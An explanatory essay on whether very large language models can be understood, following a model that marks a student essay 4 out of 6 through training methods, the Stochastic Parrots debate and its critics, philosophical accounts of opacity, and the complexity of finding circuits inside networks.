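# Whether very large language models can be adequately understood, and the risks that follow from their scale

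## How large language models are made, and what it would mean to understand one

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its core is a neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations. The numbers in those operations come from training on a very large body of text, called the training corpus. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models. People use them to draft letters, write software and answer questions, and sometimes to judge other people's writing.

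Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, asked whether language models can be too big, partly because nobody can properly document the text used to train the largest ones. People still disagree about whether these models can be understood well enough to rely on, and the dispute is hard to follow without knowing how a model is made and what there is to understand in it. The example of a model that gives a student's essay 4 out of 6 will help explain both.

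### From text to a trained model

A network works on numbers, so developers first cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give each token in a fixed vocabulary its own number. They commonly build the vocabulary by starting from single characters and repeatedly merging the pair that most often occurs side by side, so frequent words become one token and rare words several. The model card for *Kimi K3*, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, lists a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens. The number of tokens in a given text depends on the vocabulary. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a South Korean model, puts the training text at 12.5 trillion tokens using the developer's own method of cutting text and at more than 15 trillion using any of the alternatives it compared.

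Training then repeats one exercise an enormous number of times. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program computes an error, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the text is "The essay makes a strong" and the next token is "argument". If the network gave "argument" a probability of 0.20, the error is 1.61. If it gave a probability of 0.50, the error would be 0.69, and if it gave a probability of 1, the error would be zero.

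The program next works out, for each adjustable number (or parameter) in the network, whether a small increase would make the error larger or smaller, and shifts the parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. In symbols, θ ← θ − η∇L, where θ is all the parameters together, L is the average error over a batch of text, ∇L is the direction in which that error rises fastest, and η is the size of the step. The procedure contains no explicit rules about grammar, history or the qualities of a good essay, but a network learns something about all of these because they help it predict text.

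After this stage, the model can continue text but does little else on request. If asked to mark a student's essay, it might write the next paragraph instead, so developers train it further. DeepSeek, another Chinese company, describes its method in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The company first makes separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. Each specialist trains on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring system rates them, and the program adjusts the parameters to make highly rated answers more likely. Finally, a single model writes its own text while the program adjusts its parameters to bring its probabilities closer to those of the specialists.

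*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that DeepSeek kept this recipe for its next model and made substantive changes only to the data and the practice tasks. So two models can share a published method and still differ in most of what they learned. For example, on *JFinBench* (2026), a test built from Japanese financial certification exams, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 3.5 points higher than Kimi K3. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further, and the two have the same number of parameters.

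### How large is large

No threshold separates a large language model from a small one. Bender and colleagues listed twelve models from 2019 to early 2021 with their parameter counts and, for all but one, the size of their training data in gigabytes. Switch-C had about 4,600 times as many parameters as BERT, an earlier Google model, and about 47 times as much training text. Parameters and text need not grow together, since Google's T5-11B was trained on the same 745 gigabytes as Switch-C but had less than a hundredth of its parameters.

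The best evidence for more recent model sizes comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. DeepSeek R1, from January 2025, had 671 billion parameters, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), and Moonshot's Kimi K2 reached about a trillion later that year. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and described it as the world's largest open-weight system (Reuters, *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model*, 2026). It released the parameters on 27 July (Lv, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, 2026). The largest corpus in the table below belongs to a much smaller model, MiMo V2.5, from the electronics company Xiaomi, according to its model card.

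| Model | Year | Parameters | Training corpus | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2019 | 340 million | 16 GB | Bender and colleagues |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 570 GB | Bender and colleagues |
| Switch-C | 2021 | 1.57 trillion | 745 GB | Bender and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion tokens | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 2026 | 310 billion | about 48 trillion tokens | *MiMo V2.5* |
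| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2026 | 552 billion | 45 trillion tokens, text and images | *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2.8 trillion | no figure in the model card | *Kimi K3* |

The headline parameter count has less than doubled since Switch-C, and it overstates how much of the model processes each token. Most of the largest models are now "mixtures of experts", in which designers split much of the network into parallel parts and each token passes through only a few of them. Kimi K3 has 896 such parts in nearly every layer (one stage of the calculation) and selects 16 for each token. About 104 billion parameters therefore act on each token, fewer than in GPT-3, which used all 175 billion. The total also depends on which components are counted, as DeepSeek's figure of 552 billion for V4.1-Flash leaves out another 196 billion in a separate memory component.

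The training corpus has grown far more. Switch-C's 745 gigabytes come to a little under 200 billion tokens, at roughly four bytes of English per token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's corpus is 33 trillion tokens, well over a hundred times as many. (These totals may count a passage again each time training repeats it.) Someone reading 300 tokens a minute without sleep would need about 200,000 years to read 33 trillion tokens.

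OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their leading models, so outsiders estimate them. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, derives lower bounds from how well a model reproduces well-known texts, which larger models tend to do better. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates size from factual knowledge, calibrated on 93 open-weight models. Its estimates give little more than an order of magnitude. The largest for a closed model is around five trillion parameters, but the 90% prediction band runs from about a third of that to about three times it, and the method underestimates models that often decline to answer.

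### What the builders know

A programmer writing a marking program by hand might include a rule that takes off a point if the essay has no conclusion. Anyone could later read that rule and object to it. A language model contains no such line. Its developers wrote the training program, chose the corpus and decided the shape of the network, but training set the parameters through a vast number of small corrections. Nobody picked their values or assigned any of them a function. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' inner workings, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". They use the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and they warn that this gap may widen as models grow.

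Anyone with enough hardware can look at all 2.8 trillion numbers in Kimi K3, an open-weight model, and repeat every multiplication that led to a given answer. They would still lack a description of those numbers that is short enough for a person to follow and accurate enough to rely on. Open-weight models are therefore not quite the black boxes that people often call them.

Whether people understand a model is a separate question from whether the model understands language. Bender and colleagues held that language models do not understand language, and that they succeed only at tasks that can be done by manipulating its form. Accepting or rejecting that view would not help anyone explain where the 4 out of 6 came from. Engineers understand a pocket calculator completely, though hardly anyone thinks it understands arithmetic, while an experienced examiner understands essays even though nobody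 can trace how the examiner's brain produces a mark.

### Four things to understand about a mark

Suppose a language model marks a student's essay arguing that a town should close its main street to cars. The student wants to know what would have earned a 5. The teacher must decide whether to trust the model with the rest of the class, and the examining body has to defend thousands of marks like this one. Four kinds of knowledge are relevant to their questions: what was in the training corpus, how the model computes an answer, how it will behave in new cases, and why it gave this essay the mark it did. Having one of these does not guarantee having the others.

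Knowledge of the corpus would help the examining body most. If the corpus included its past papers and marked sample answers, close agreement between the model and human examiners on those papers would be weak evidence of agreement on next year's. If it held few essays by people writing in a second language, the body would know to test the model hardest on such essays. A teacher could find out whether the books on the syllabus were well covered. The student would learn almost nothing, because even a complete list of documents wouldn't explain why this essay got a 4. The information is also hard to get. *Motif 3* describes its corpus only by category, with general web documents the largest part and source code, mathematics and synthetic question-and-answer pairs among the rest, so a reader can't tell whether past papers were included. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a comparison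 of sixteen notable open releases found none that came with the full recipe for its data.

To find the mechanism that produces the 4, researchers look for patterns of internal activity that represent something recognisable, and for connected parts that carry out a task together. They might find that the mark depends on a signal that tracks the essay's length, or on one that tracks whether the writer answers an objection. The examining body could compare this finding with its mark scheme. It would also have some basis for predicting the marks of untested essays, since a mechanism that rewards length will presumably still do so next year. If the mechanism does reward length, the teacher would know to be suspicious of high marks for long, empty essays. The finding would help the student only if someone traced how the mechanism worked on the essay about the main street.

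Prediction requires none of that. The examining body can have experienced examiners mark 5,000 essays, run the same essays through the model, and count how often the marks differ and in which direction. Suppose the model's mark is within one point of the examiners' on 95% of essays but tends to be too low on short ones. The teacher then knows which essays to reread, and a student who wrote a short one has a reason to ask for a second marker. For most everyday decisions, prediction is probably the most useful of the four, and it is the easiest to get. But the results apply only to essays like those in the trial, marked by the same model. If a supplier replaced Kimi K3 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the parameter count would not change, but the old results would no longer show how reliable the marks were.

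The student's question, why the essay got a 4 and not a 5, may be the hardest to answer, and part of the answer may be chance. The model produces a set of probabilities, such as 0.55 for "4", 0.30 for "5" and 0.15 for "3". If the software draws from these at random, the same essay gets a 5 on about three runs in ten. An operator can make the software always choose the most likely token, which makes the mark repeatable but doesn't change the model's probabilities.

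The student can ask the model for its reasons, and it will give fluent ones, perhaps that the essay ignores the shopkeepers' side. But those reasons are also predicted text, and the training procedure does not guarantee that they describe the computation that produced the 4. To test this reason, the student can add a paragraph about the shopkeepers and resubmit the essay, several times if the marks vary. The reason has some support if this paragraph raises the mark and an equally long and well-written paragraph on a side issue does not. If the reason passes this test, the teacher can use it to help the student improve. The examining body needs reasons that have been tested this way for appeals, because even with a 95% agreement rate, the student appealing may be in the other 5%.

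How well we need to understand a model that marks essays depends on what the mark is for. On a practice draft, where a bad mark does little harm, a trial on a hundred essays from similar classes is likely to be enough, and nobody has to examine the model's internals. A mark that helps decide a university place needs a much larger trial, with separate results for different groups of students, and a reason for the individual mark that withstands a challenge. Examining bodies already work this way with human markers. They cannot inspect markers' brains, so they train markers, check samples of their work and hear appeals. But even a very large trial could not support a promise that no essay will ever lose marks because of the writer's dialect. That promise covers essays nobody has written yet, so the examining body would have to know something about how the model works.

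## The argument that language models can be too big, and its critics

Bender and colleagues argued in a 2021 paper that nobody could answer questions about what writing the largest models were trained on and who wrote it, and that developers should therefore stop collecting text the way they did. An examining body, for example, might want to know how much dialect writing was in a model's training corpus, and who wrote it, before letting the model mark essays written in dialect. The paper had four named authors. Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major were at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who signed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", together led Google's team on the ethics of AI.

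In late 2020 Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or take its employees' names off it. She asked the company for its reasons and said that she would plan her departure if it didn't give them. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, but Gebru says she was fired. Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, said that the research "didn't meet our bar" and that it left out recent work on saving energy and reducing bias, according to e-Discovery Team's *Navigating the High Seas of AI*.

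### From web text to harm without recourse

The argument begins with who writes on the web. OpenAI collected the training text for GPT-2, a 2019 model, by following links that people had posted on Reddit. A 2016 survey found that 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's editors put the share of women and girls at between 8.8% and 15%. Some people feel unwelcome on the big sites and write elsewhere, where a collecting program is less likely to find them. For example, older people write blogs about age discrimination, but few sites link to these blogs, so a program that follows links will often miss them. Bender and colleagues concluded that racist, misogynistic and ageist views are more common in web text than in the population. The survey figures support only a weaker claim about whose writing and choices fill the corpus. Finding out which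 views it contains requires examining the text.

Filtering narrows the corpus further. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a program to keep web pages that resembled Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit, and nobody measured what the program threw out. Switch-C's training corpus left out every page containing any of about 400 words, most of them related to sex. This removes pornography and some hate speech, but also pages from sites that LGBTQ people run for one another, where some of those words are ordinary vocabulary.

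A training corpus also ends at a fixed date, while attitudes keep changing. As the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia's editors wrote more about police shootings and revised articles on earlier ones. A model trained before those edits would keep the earlier framing, a problem Bender and colleagues called "value-lock". They doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain often enough to keep up. That doubt has not held up well, since developers now release new models several times a year. But a new model is often an old one with some extra training, as Kimi K3.1 Pro is, and most of what it learned still comes from the older text.

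Bender and colleagues thought that testing the finished model for the resulting biases was valuable but incomplete. Auditors usually score a model's output with another program, which may have biases of its own. For example, Perspective API, a common tool for detecting toxic language, tends to give worse scores to sentences that mention marginalised groups. Auditors also have to decide in advance which groups to compare, and most began with categories from American discrimination law, such as race and gender. If a model used to mark students' work took points off for phrases common among one caste in India, an audit by race and gender would probably miss it.

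Documentation matters to the argument because someone who suspects a bias knows where to start looking if the developer has recorded where its text came from, how it chose the text and whom the text represents. Bender and colleagues described a developer as being in "documentation debt" when its dataset has no such record and has grown too large for anyone to write one afterwards. In their words, "undocumented training data perpetuates harm without recourse". They proposed that developers set aside money for documentation when planning a dataset, and collect only as much text as they can document thoroughly with that money. In slides for a September 2021 talk, they gave this rule as the answer to "How big is too big?", so the limit depends on what a developer can document rather than on a fixed number of tokens.

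How strict the rule is depends on what "thoroughly" means. If documenting a corpus means reading all of it, the rule forbids every leading model, since one person would need about 200,000 years to read DeepSeek-V4-Pro's corpus alone. But the records that Bender and colleagues had in mind mostly concern how and why a developer collected the text and whom it might harm, which the developer can document source by source. Developers can learn a good deal more by sampling. For example, ten thousand randomly chosen pages are enough to estimate the share of a corpus that is in dialect to within about one percentage point, however large the corpus is.

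Sampling works much less well for rare material. Suppose 100 pages contain something harmful, such as a private person's address. A checker has to look at about 3% of the corpus to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. That is 30,000 pages out of a million, or 30 million out of a billion. A program could search all billion pages for the address, but only if somebody knew to search for it. So a larger corpus is harder to document, at least where a few pages can do damage.

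### Form without meaning

Bender and colleagues' separate claim that a language model is a "stochastic parrot" became much better known. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. The phrase describes a system that strings together pieces of language according to how they tend to combine, "without any reference to meaning".

The argument builds on earlier reasoning in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), which Bender and Koller (2020) wrote after a long dispute on Twitter. The essay *To Dissect an Octopus* traces that dispute back to a blog post. Bender and Koller define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. In symbols, M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions and I is the set of things people intend to communicate. M contains each pair (*e*, *i*) in which someone can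 use the expression *e* to convey the intention *i*, and understanding means getting from *e* to *i*. Because a system trained only on text is given expressions without the intentions behind them, Bender and Koller concluded that it cannot learn M, and that more text would not help.

Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people on separate islands. The octopus knows no English but is extremely good at statistics, and eventually it can cut the cable and impersonate one of them in small talk. Then the other islander, chased by a bear, asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't give a useful answer because it has never connected the word "sticks" with actual sticks. GPT-2 replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller typed in a similar plea.

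Experiments at the time supported the same conclusion. BERT had done surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments. Its score fell to chance when researchers added examples that negated part of the originals, so that certain words no longer predicted the answer.

Bender and colleagues argued that readers supply the meaning they find in a language model's text. We interpret a sentence by imagining who wrote it and what that person wanted, even when no such person exists. This habit can do harm. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after software translated his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, as "attack them" in Hebrew. When a mistranslation is fluent, a reader who doesn't know the original language has no sign that it is wrong. A student is in much the same position when reading a model's fluent explanation for a score of 4, which no person wrote.

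### Whether size is the problem

The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2021), in *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, agreed with most of the paper's content but thought its title asked the wrong question. He argued that none of its concerns was about model size. Energy use depends on how a model computes. Switch-C had the most parameters of any model on the paper's list but was one of the more efficient, while a small model that uses the same parameters repeatedly can use a lot of energy. Developers can also train small models on bad text, and small models can be racist or sexist, are as much parrots as large ones, and have workings that people can't explain either. Goldberg thought the framing was dangerous as well as mistaken, because people who hear that the risk lies in size may conclude that small models are fine.

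Gebru replied on social media that "size" also meant the size of the training data. Goldberg still objected that the paper had shown only that a large corpus isn't automatically diverse or good, which is no reason to expect a large corpus of good text to be worse than a small one. In his view, quality is what matters, and experiments would have to show whether models get worse beyond some amount of data.

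I think Goldberg is right about most of the paper, but in this reply he doesn't address documentation debt. Somebody has to find out what is in a corpus of trillions of tokens before anyone can call it good, and finding out becomes harder as the corpus grows.

One of several readers who replied under Goldberg's piece, signing as Mark, disputed the claim that small models are just as opaque. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so anyone can see what each input contributed. With a billion weights, such a model would be extremely difficult to interpret. Mark also imagined a model with 100 parameters that wrote as well as GPT-3, and suggested that specialists could work out how it operated, by brute force if necessary. Nobody knows how to build such a model, and it may be impossible. The linear example still shows that size alone can make a model hard to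 understand, but it concerns the number of parameters, whereas the 2021 argument about documentation concerns the amount of text.

Another reader, posting as romanwerpachowski, pointed out that small datasets miss small groups. A German credit dataset that researchers often use to study fairness has 1,000 entries. About 60,000 Sorbs, a Slavic minority, live in Germany, so a random sample of 1,000 residents would contain fewer than one on average. Collecting only as much data as one can document may therefore leave out some of the people the rule should protect. A developer can make up for this by seeking out text from small groups, as Bender and colleagues recommended, but someone then has to decide which groups to include.

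### Who chooses the text

Goldberg's other complaint was about this kind of decision. Developers can aim for a model that reflects its training text, or for one that reflects language as they think it should be. He thought Bender and colleagues took the second aim for granted, with values he called North American and left-leaning. But a model whose training text contained no slurs can't recognise one, which makes it useless for filtering abuse. Historians may want a model that keeps the prejudices of an old body of text, and novelists need characters who swear. Goldberg would rather leave the model alone and put any necessary restrictions in the application that uses it.

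Some readers thought Goldberg was attacking a position that the authors didn't hold. On what seems to me the better reading, the passage he objected to mostly describes what could go wrong if a model produces certain kinds of text, and doesn't prescribe what every model must do. Another reader objected that text from the web is a poor stand-in for the world. Goldberg answered that he only wanted models to reflect their own corpus, and conceded that they probably don't do even that, since they tend to exaggerate common patterns and lose rare ones.

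The philosopher of science Michael Lissack (2021) was much harsher in *The Slodderwetenschap (Sloppy Science) of Stochastic Parrots*, which responded to a draft of *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* circulated in December 2020. He praised the draft's discussion of what it means to say that a black box "works", and its warning to the public about fluent text. But he called it advocacy presented as research, and listed twelve unstated assumptions that he thought it relied on. Among them were that an action is fair only if it benefits the worst-off, that black-box methods are always inferior, and that some people are fit to choose what goes into a corpus. He also complained that it covered the drawbacks of large models but not the benefits, and warned that curation, the deliberate selection of training text, could turn into censorship.

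The list is Lissack's reconstruction, and the argument about documentation doesn't depend on its strongest claims. A researcher can want to know what is in a corpus without believing that every black box is inferior. Lissack's complaint about trade-offs is stronger. The published paper says researchers should weigh benefits against risks, and it discusses one benefit at some length, better automatic captions for deaf people, but it never weighs the two.

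The computational linguist Anna Rogers answered both critics in *Changing the World by Changing the Data* (2021). She mainly argued that nobody can avoid curation, because a developer who downloads whatever is easiest to get has also decided whose language the model will learn. Rogers accepted that someone studying racism on Reddit should leave the racist comments in, but she argued that the researcher has to know whether the corpus fairly represents the people under study, which takes more documentation than developers usually provide. People who would rather remove bias with software face similar work, because they must define what to remove, build a test for it and make sure the test doesn't overlap with the training text. Rogers answered Lissack's charge of advocacy by quoting a colleague's remark that papers argue for research agendas all the time.

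Rogers left open whose values should go into a corpus. She thought developers could choose differently for different purposes, provided they said what they had chosen. This removes much of the worry about censorship, because the rule requires developers to record their choices rather than follow a list of approved opinions. Rogers included grading students' work among the uses that could have lasting effects on people's lives. A school could reasonably buy a grading model trained mainly on American essays, but it would need to know that the model had been trained that way.

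### Which claims depend on size

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) mixes claims about the training data and the number of parameters with claims that apply to language models of any size. Separating them resolves much of the disagreement with Goldberg.

| Claim | What it depends on | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Web text over-represents some groups | Any model trained on web text | More web text mostly adds more from the same people |
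| Filters remove some groups' writing | Partly corpus size | People can pick a small corpus by hand, but a large one needs automatic filters |
| Fixed text preserves older attitudes | Partly parameter count and corpus size | Any model's text stops at a date, but a larger model costs more to retrain on newer text |
| Audits miss biases nobody thought of | Any model | Auditors choose the categories in advance |
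| A corpus can be too large to document | Corpus size | Checking for rare material takes more work as the corpus grows |
| Models give away private details from their training text | Parameter count | The paper cites a finding that larger models do this more readily |
| Models handle form without meaning | Any model trained only on text | The amount of text makes no difference to the argument |
| Fluent text misleads readers | Fluency | Larger models have tended to write more fluently |

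Goldberg's claim that none of the concerns is about model size is true of most of them, but the one about private details is about size, and the one about older attitudes partly is. In a 2024 paper quoted in Language Log's *Stochastic parrots extended*, the computational linguist Philip Resnik argues that harmful bias is inevitable in large language models as currently designed. If he is right, a smaller and better documented corpus would make the bias easier to trace but wouldn't remove it.

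### The parrot after the proofs of 2026

The claim about meaning looks much weaker than it did in 2021. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had produced with the company's model Claude. The proof consists of 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematics library confirmed the proof the next day. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) meant his title, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, as a joke, and soon had to add a note for readers who thought he was insulting the models.

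The blog post *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* argues that the claim that language models are parrots is refuted on some readings and still valid on others, which seems right. If a parrot is a system that can only repeat or shuffle passages from its training text, Claude isn't one, since nobody had written a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for it to repeat. Bender and Koller expected a system trained on form to break down when people asked for something new, because it would have to memorise infinitely many replies. Today's models don't break down this way.

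This doesn't quite refute the 2020 argument, because Bender and Koller were writing about systems trained only to predict text. They allowed that a system might learn some of what computer code means from unit tests, which state what output a program should give for a given input, if its developers had equipped it to interpret them. Developers now commonly add reinforcement learning. A model that is rewarded when its code runs, or when a proof checker accepts its proof, is learning from more than form. So the argument could be sound and still not apply to most of the models people use.

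Bender and Koller tied meaning to what a speaker intends to communicate. Lean does not consider anyone's intentions when it checks a proof, so someone who holds that words have meaning only when a speaker means something by them can keep that view whatever models achieve.

Bender has kept up the criticism in works that predate the Riemann proof. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna published *The AI Con*, a book against the hype around AI, in 2025. In an interview the same year, *Unsafe AI for Education*, Bender discussed the parrot metaphor and its influence on education. The slides for Bender's February 2026 lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, urge humanities scholars to resist calls to use AI in teaching and scholarship.

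De Toffoli and Duede object to the proof for a different reason. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they argue that a proof ought to give people insight, and that the AI proofs don't. Their objection is about what people understand, so it would apply even if Claude understood every line.

Documentation debt is also independent of the parrot claim. Even if a marking model understood English as well as any examiner, it could have learned from its corpus to give dialect essays lower marks, as a human examiner might from years of reading. The examining body would still need to know what was in that corpus, just as it would if the model understood nothing. No program can check an essay mark of 4 out of 6 the way a computer can check each step of the Riemann proof, which is unusual in that people can trust it without knowing what Claude learned from.

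## What philosophy and mathematics say about the limits of understanding

Well before today's chatbots existed, philosophers were writing about computations that nobody can follow. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) gave a definition that many philosophers still start from. A process is "epistemically opaque" to a person at a given time if the person does not then know every epistemically relevant element of the process, such as the steps that justify its result. It is "essentially" opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

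By this definition, a model can be opaque to a teacher but not to an engineer, or opaque today but not in ten years. Whether a language model is essentially opaque depends on what counts as relevant. About 104 billion of Kimi K3's parameters act on each token, so a person doing one multiplication a second would need roughly 3,300 years to follow the choice of a single token. If every multiplication is relevant, no human will ever know enough. But an examining body may need only a few facts, such as whether a mark depends on the essay's length, and nothing in human nature prevents people from learning them.

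Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, argued that following the steps is the wrong goal anyway. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to follow, yet people can understand it afterwards from the code and the logs. And someone who has traced one input through a program may have no idea how it treats other inputs. Creel distinguished three kinds of transparency:

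- Functional transparency is knowing the algorithm, meaning the high-level rules that turn an input into an output.
- Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm. Cosmologists lacked it when two standard software packages contained coding errors that nobody noticed until a team compared their results.
- Run transparency is knowing what happened on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the data. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a telescope carried by a balloon, and nobody could discover that by reading the code.

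Having one of these kinds of transparency doesn't guarantee having another. People know the algorithm that trains a neural network but usually not the one the network has learned, so they lack functional transparency. An examining body can still come close to run transparency. If it keeps the essay, the instructions sent with it, the exact version of the model and the random numbers used, it can reproduce the 4 out of 6 at an appeal, but it still won't know what rule produced that score.

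### Understanding the essay through the model

Opacity may matter less when people use a model to learn about something other than the model itself. *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (Sullivan, 2022) argues this using the economist Thomas Schelling's simple model of segregation. Two kinds of coin sit on a checkerboard, and a coin moves if more than 70% of its neighbours are the other kind. After enough moves, the board is segregated. This model is easy to understand completely, but it didn't explain segregation in any real city until researchers had some evidence that people's preferences about neighbours affect where they live. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty", and argues that it limits what we can learn from a model more than the model's complexity does.

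Deep Patient, a neural network trained on the medical records of about 700,000 people, shows that schizophrenia and dozens of other conditions can be predicted from records alone. But to explain why an entry in a record is associated with a disease, doctors would need evidence that the network relies on real differences between patients rather than quirks of the dataset.

The same applies to marks: a rule that gives one point for every hundred words is transparent but a poor guide to an essay's quality. But Sullivan accepts that a black box can prevent people from understanding the model itself, and the examining body needs that understanding when it has to promise something about future marks. The two kinds of understanding also overlap. Sullivan mentions an image classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. People can discover such a fault by checking which parts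 of the picture the classifier used, so they sometimes need to learn a little about how a model works to establish its link to the world.

### Understanding the recipe

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) proposed understanding a network through the way people make it. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students learn to understand those lines. The trained network has millions of parameters, and nobody can satisfactorily explain how it tells a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording concluded that, at least for now, people understand networks best through their architecture, their learning rule and the error that training reduces.

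They doubted that the trained parameters have a short description. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a short set of rules for playing Go well. However many rules a player has learned, the remaining ones still matter a great deal. Much of what people know about the world is like this. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, clowns often hold them, and a famous song is about red balloons. No principle implies these facts, so a system that knows them has to store them.

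One objection comes from physics, where temperature and pressure are enough for many predictions about a gas, even though it contains far too many atoms to describe one by one. Lillicrap and Kording replied that the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, while each cell in a brain may be unique and carry traces of everything since birth. They granted that a rough summary could still be useful for predicting something specific, such as eye movements.

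That concession matters because the examining body needs only an account of one or two behaviours, such as how length or dialect affects marks, and not a summary good enough to replace the model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding in this practical way, as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other goal. It also gives an example of trained parameters that did turn out to have a short description. A small network had learned to do clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2, by a method based on waves that researchers worked out only afterwards.

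Understanding the recipe also requires understanding the data, the one ingredient that doesn't fit on a few pages. As Lillicrap and Kording pointed out, you could show another person every image and label in a dataset, and they still wouldn't grasp it as a whole. A review of vision research, *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020), asks whether scientists are doomed to include all of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in their description of how vision works. The equivalent for a language model is tens of trillions of tokens, which the developer has usually not documented. Anyone who wants to understand a marking model through its recipe therefore needs the records Bender and colleagues asked for.

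Even full records might not be enough to understand training. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) argue that training is itself opaque, for reasons familiar from other complex systems. A small change in a network's random starting parameters can grow during training, just as a tiny nudge can determine which side of a roof a ball rolls down when it is balanced on the ridge. Each correction to the parameters also depends on the results of earlier ones, and all of them depend on the training data. Stein and Raidl think that removing these properties would fundamentally change how networks learn, so some of the opacity may be permanent.

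The analysis covers networks trained on labelled examples. Predicting the next token works much the same way, with the actual next token as the label. But the argument mostly limits detailed prediction. People in Europe can expect July to be warmer than January even though nobody can forecast the weather on a given day next July. Likewise, records of a corpus can show which kinds of essay to test, even if nobody can work out from them which essays will lose a point.

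### How hard it is to find a circuit

The alternative is to look inside the trained network for a circuit, a set of connected parts that together carry out one task. Suppose a network has only 100 parts. A candidate circuit can include or leave out each part, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need 40 trillion years, roughly 3,000 times the age of the universe. Each additional part doubles the number of candidates.

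This count rules out checking every candidate, but it doesn't prove that the search is hard. There are far more than 2¹⁰⁰ ways to order a list of 100 names, yet a computer can sort the list almost instantly because it doesn't have to try them all. The search for circuits is hard only if no similar shortcut exists.

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that many versions of the search probably have no quick method that always works. A method is quick here if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The paper studies multi-layer perceptrons, simple layered networks that also form part of today's language models. In one version, the task is to find a circuit C of at most *u* neurons that gives the same answer as the whole network M on a given input *x*, so that C(*x*) =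 M(*x*). This problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed circuit can be checked quickly, but a quick method for finding one would also yield quick methods for a huge family of other problems for which nobody has found any.

The difficulty remains even if the network is shallow or the search is limited to small circuits. A million neurons, for example, contain about 8 × 10²⁷ different sets of five. No fast method can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest possible size, either. The student's question has a similar problem. Barceló and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied which parts of an input explain an output. Adolfi and colleagues showed that it is hard to find a small set of input features that fixes the output whatever the other features are, even in a network with a single hidden layer.

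Some questions are much easier, as these results from Adolfi and colleagues show.

| What someone wants to find | Difficulty in the worst case |
|---|---|
| A small circuit that reproduces one answer | NP-complete |
| A small circuit that reproduces the answer to every possible input | Complete for a class believed to be harder still |
| The number of circuits that reproduce one answer | At least as hard as any NP-complete problem |
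| A circuit of any size that reproduces one answer, and one neuron it can't do without | Quick |
| Neurons that respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another | Quick |

A researcher can find a circuit with one indispensable neuron by starting with the whole network, removing neurons one at a time until the answer changes, and then putting the last one back. With 100 neurons, this takes at most 100 tests. The circuit may still contain many neurons that do nothing useful. Adolfi and colleagues think a well-known circuit-finding program, which removes a component whenever doing so has little effect, is suited to this easier problem. This would explain why it finds interesting circuits that are often larger than necessary and sometimes fail on new inputs.

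The examining body could use the last row of the table to look for neurons that are active on dialect essays but not on others. These neurons might not affect the mark, but someone could check by switching them off and marking the essays again.

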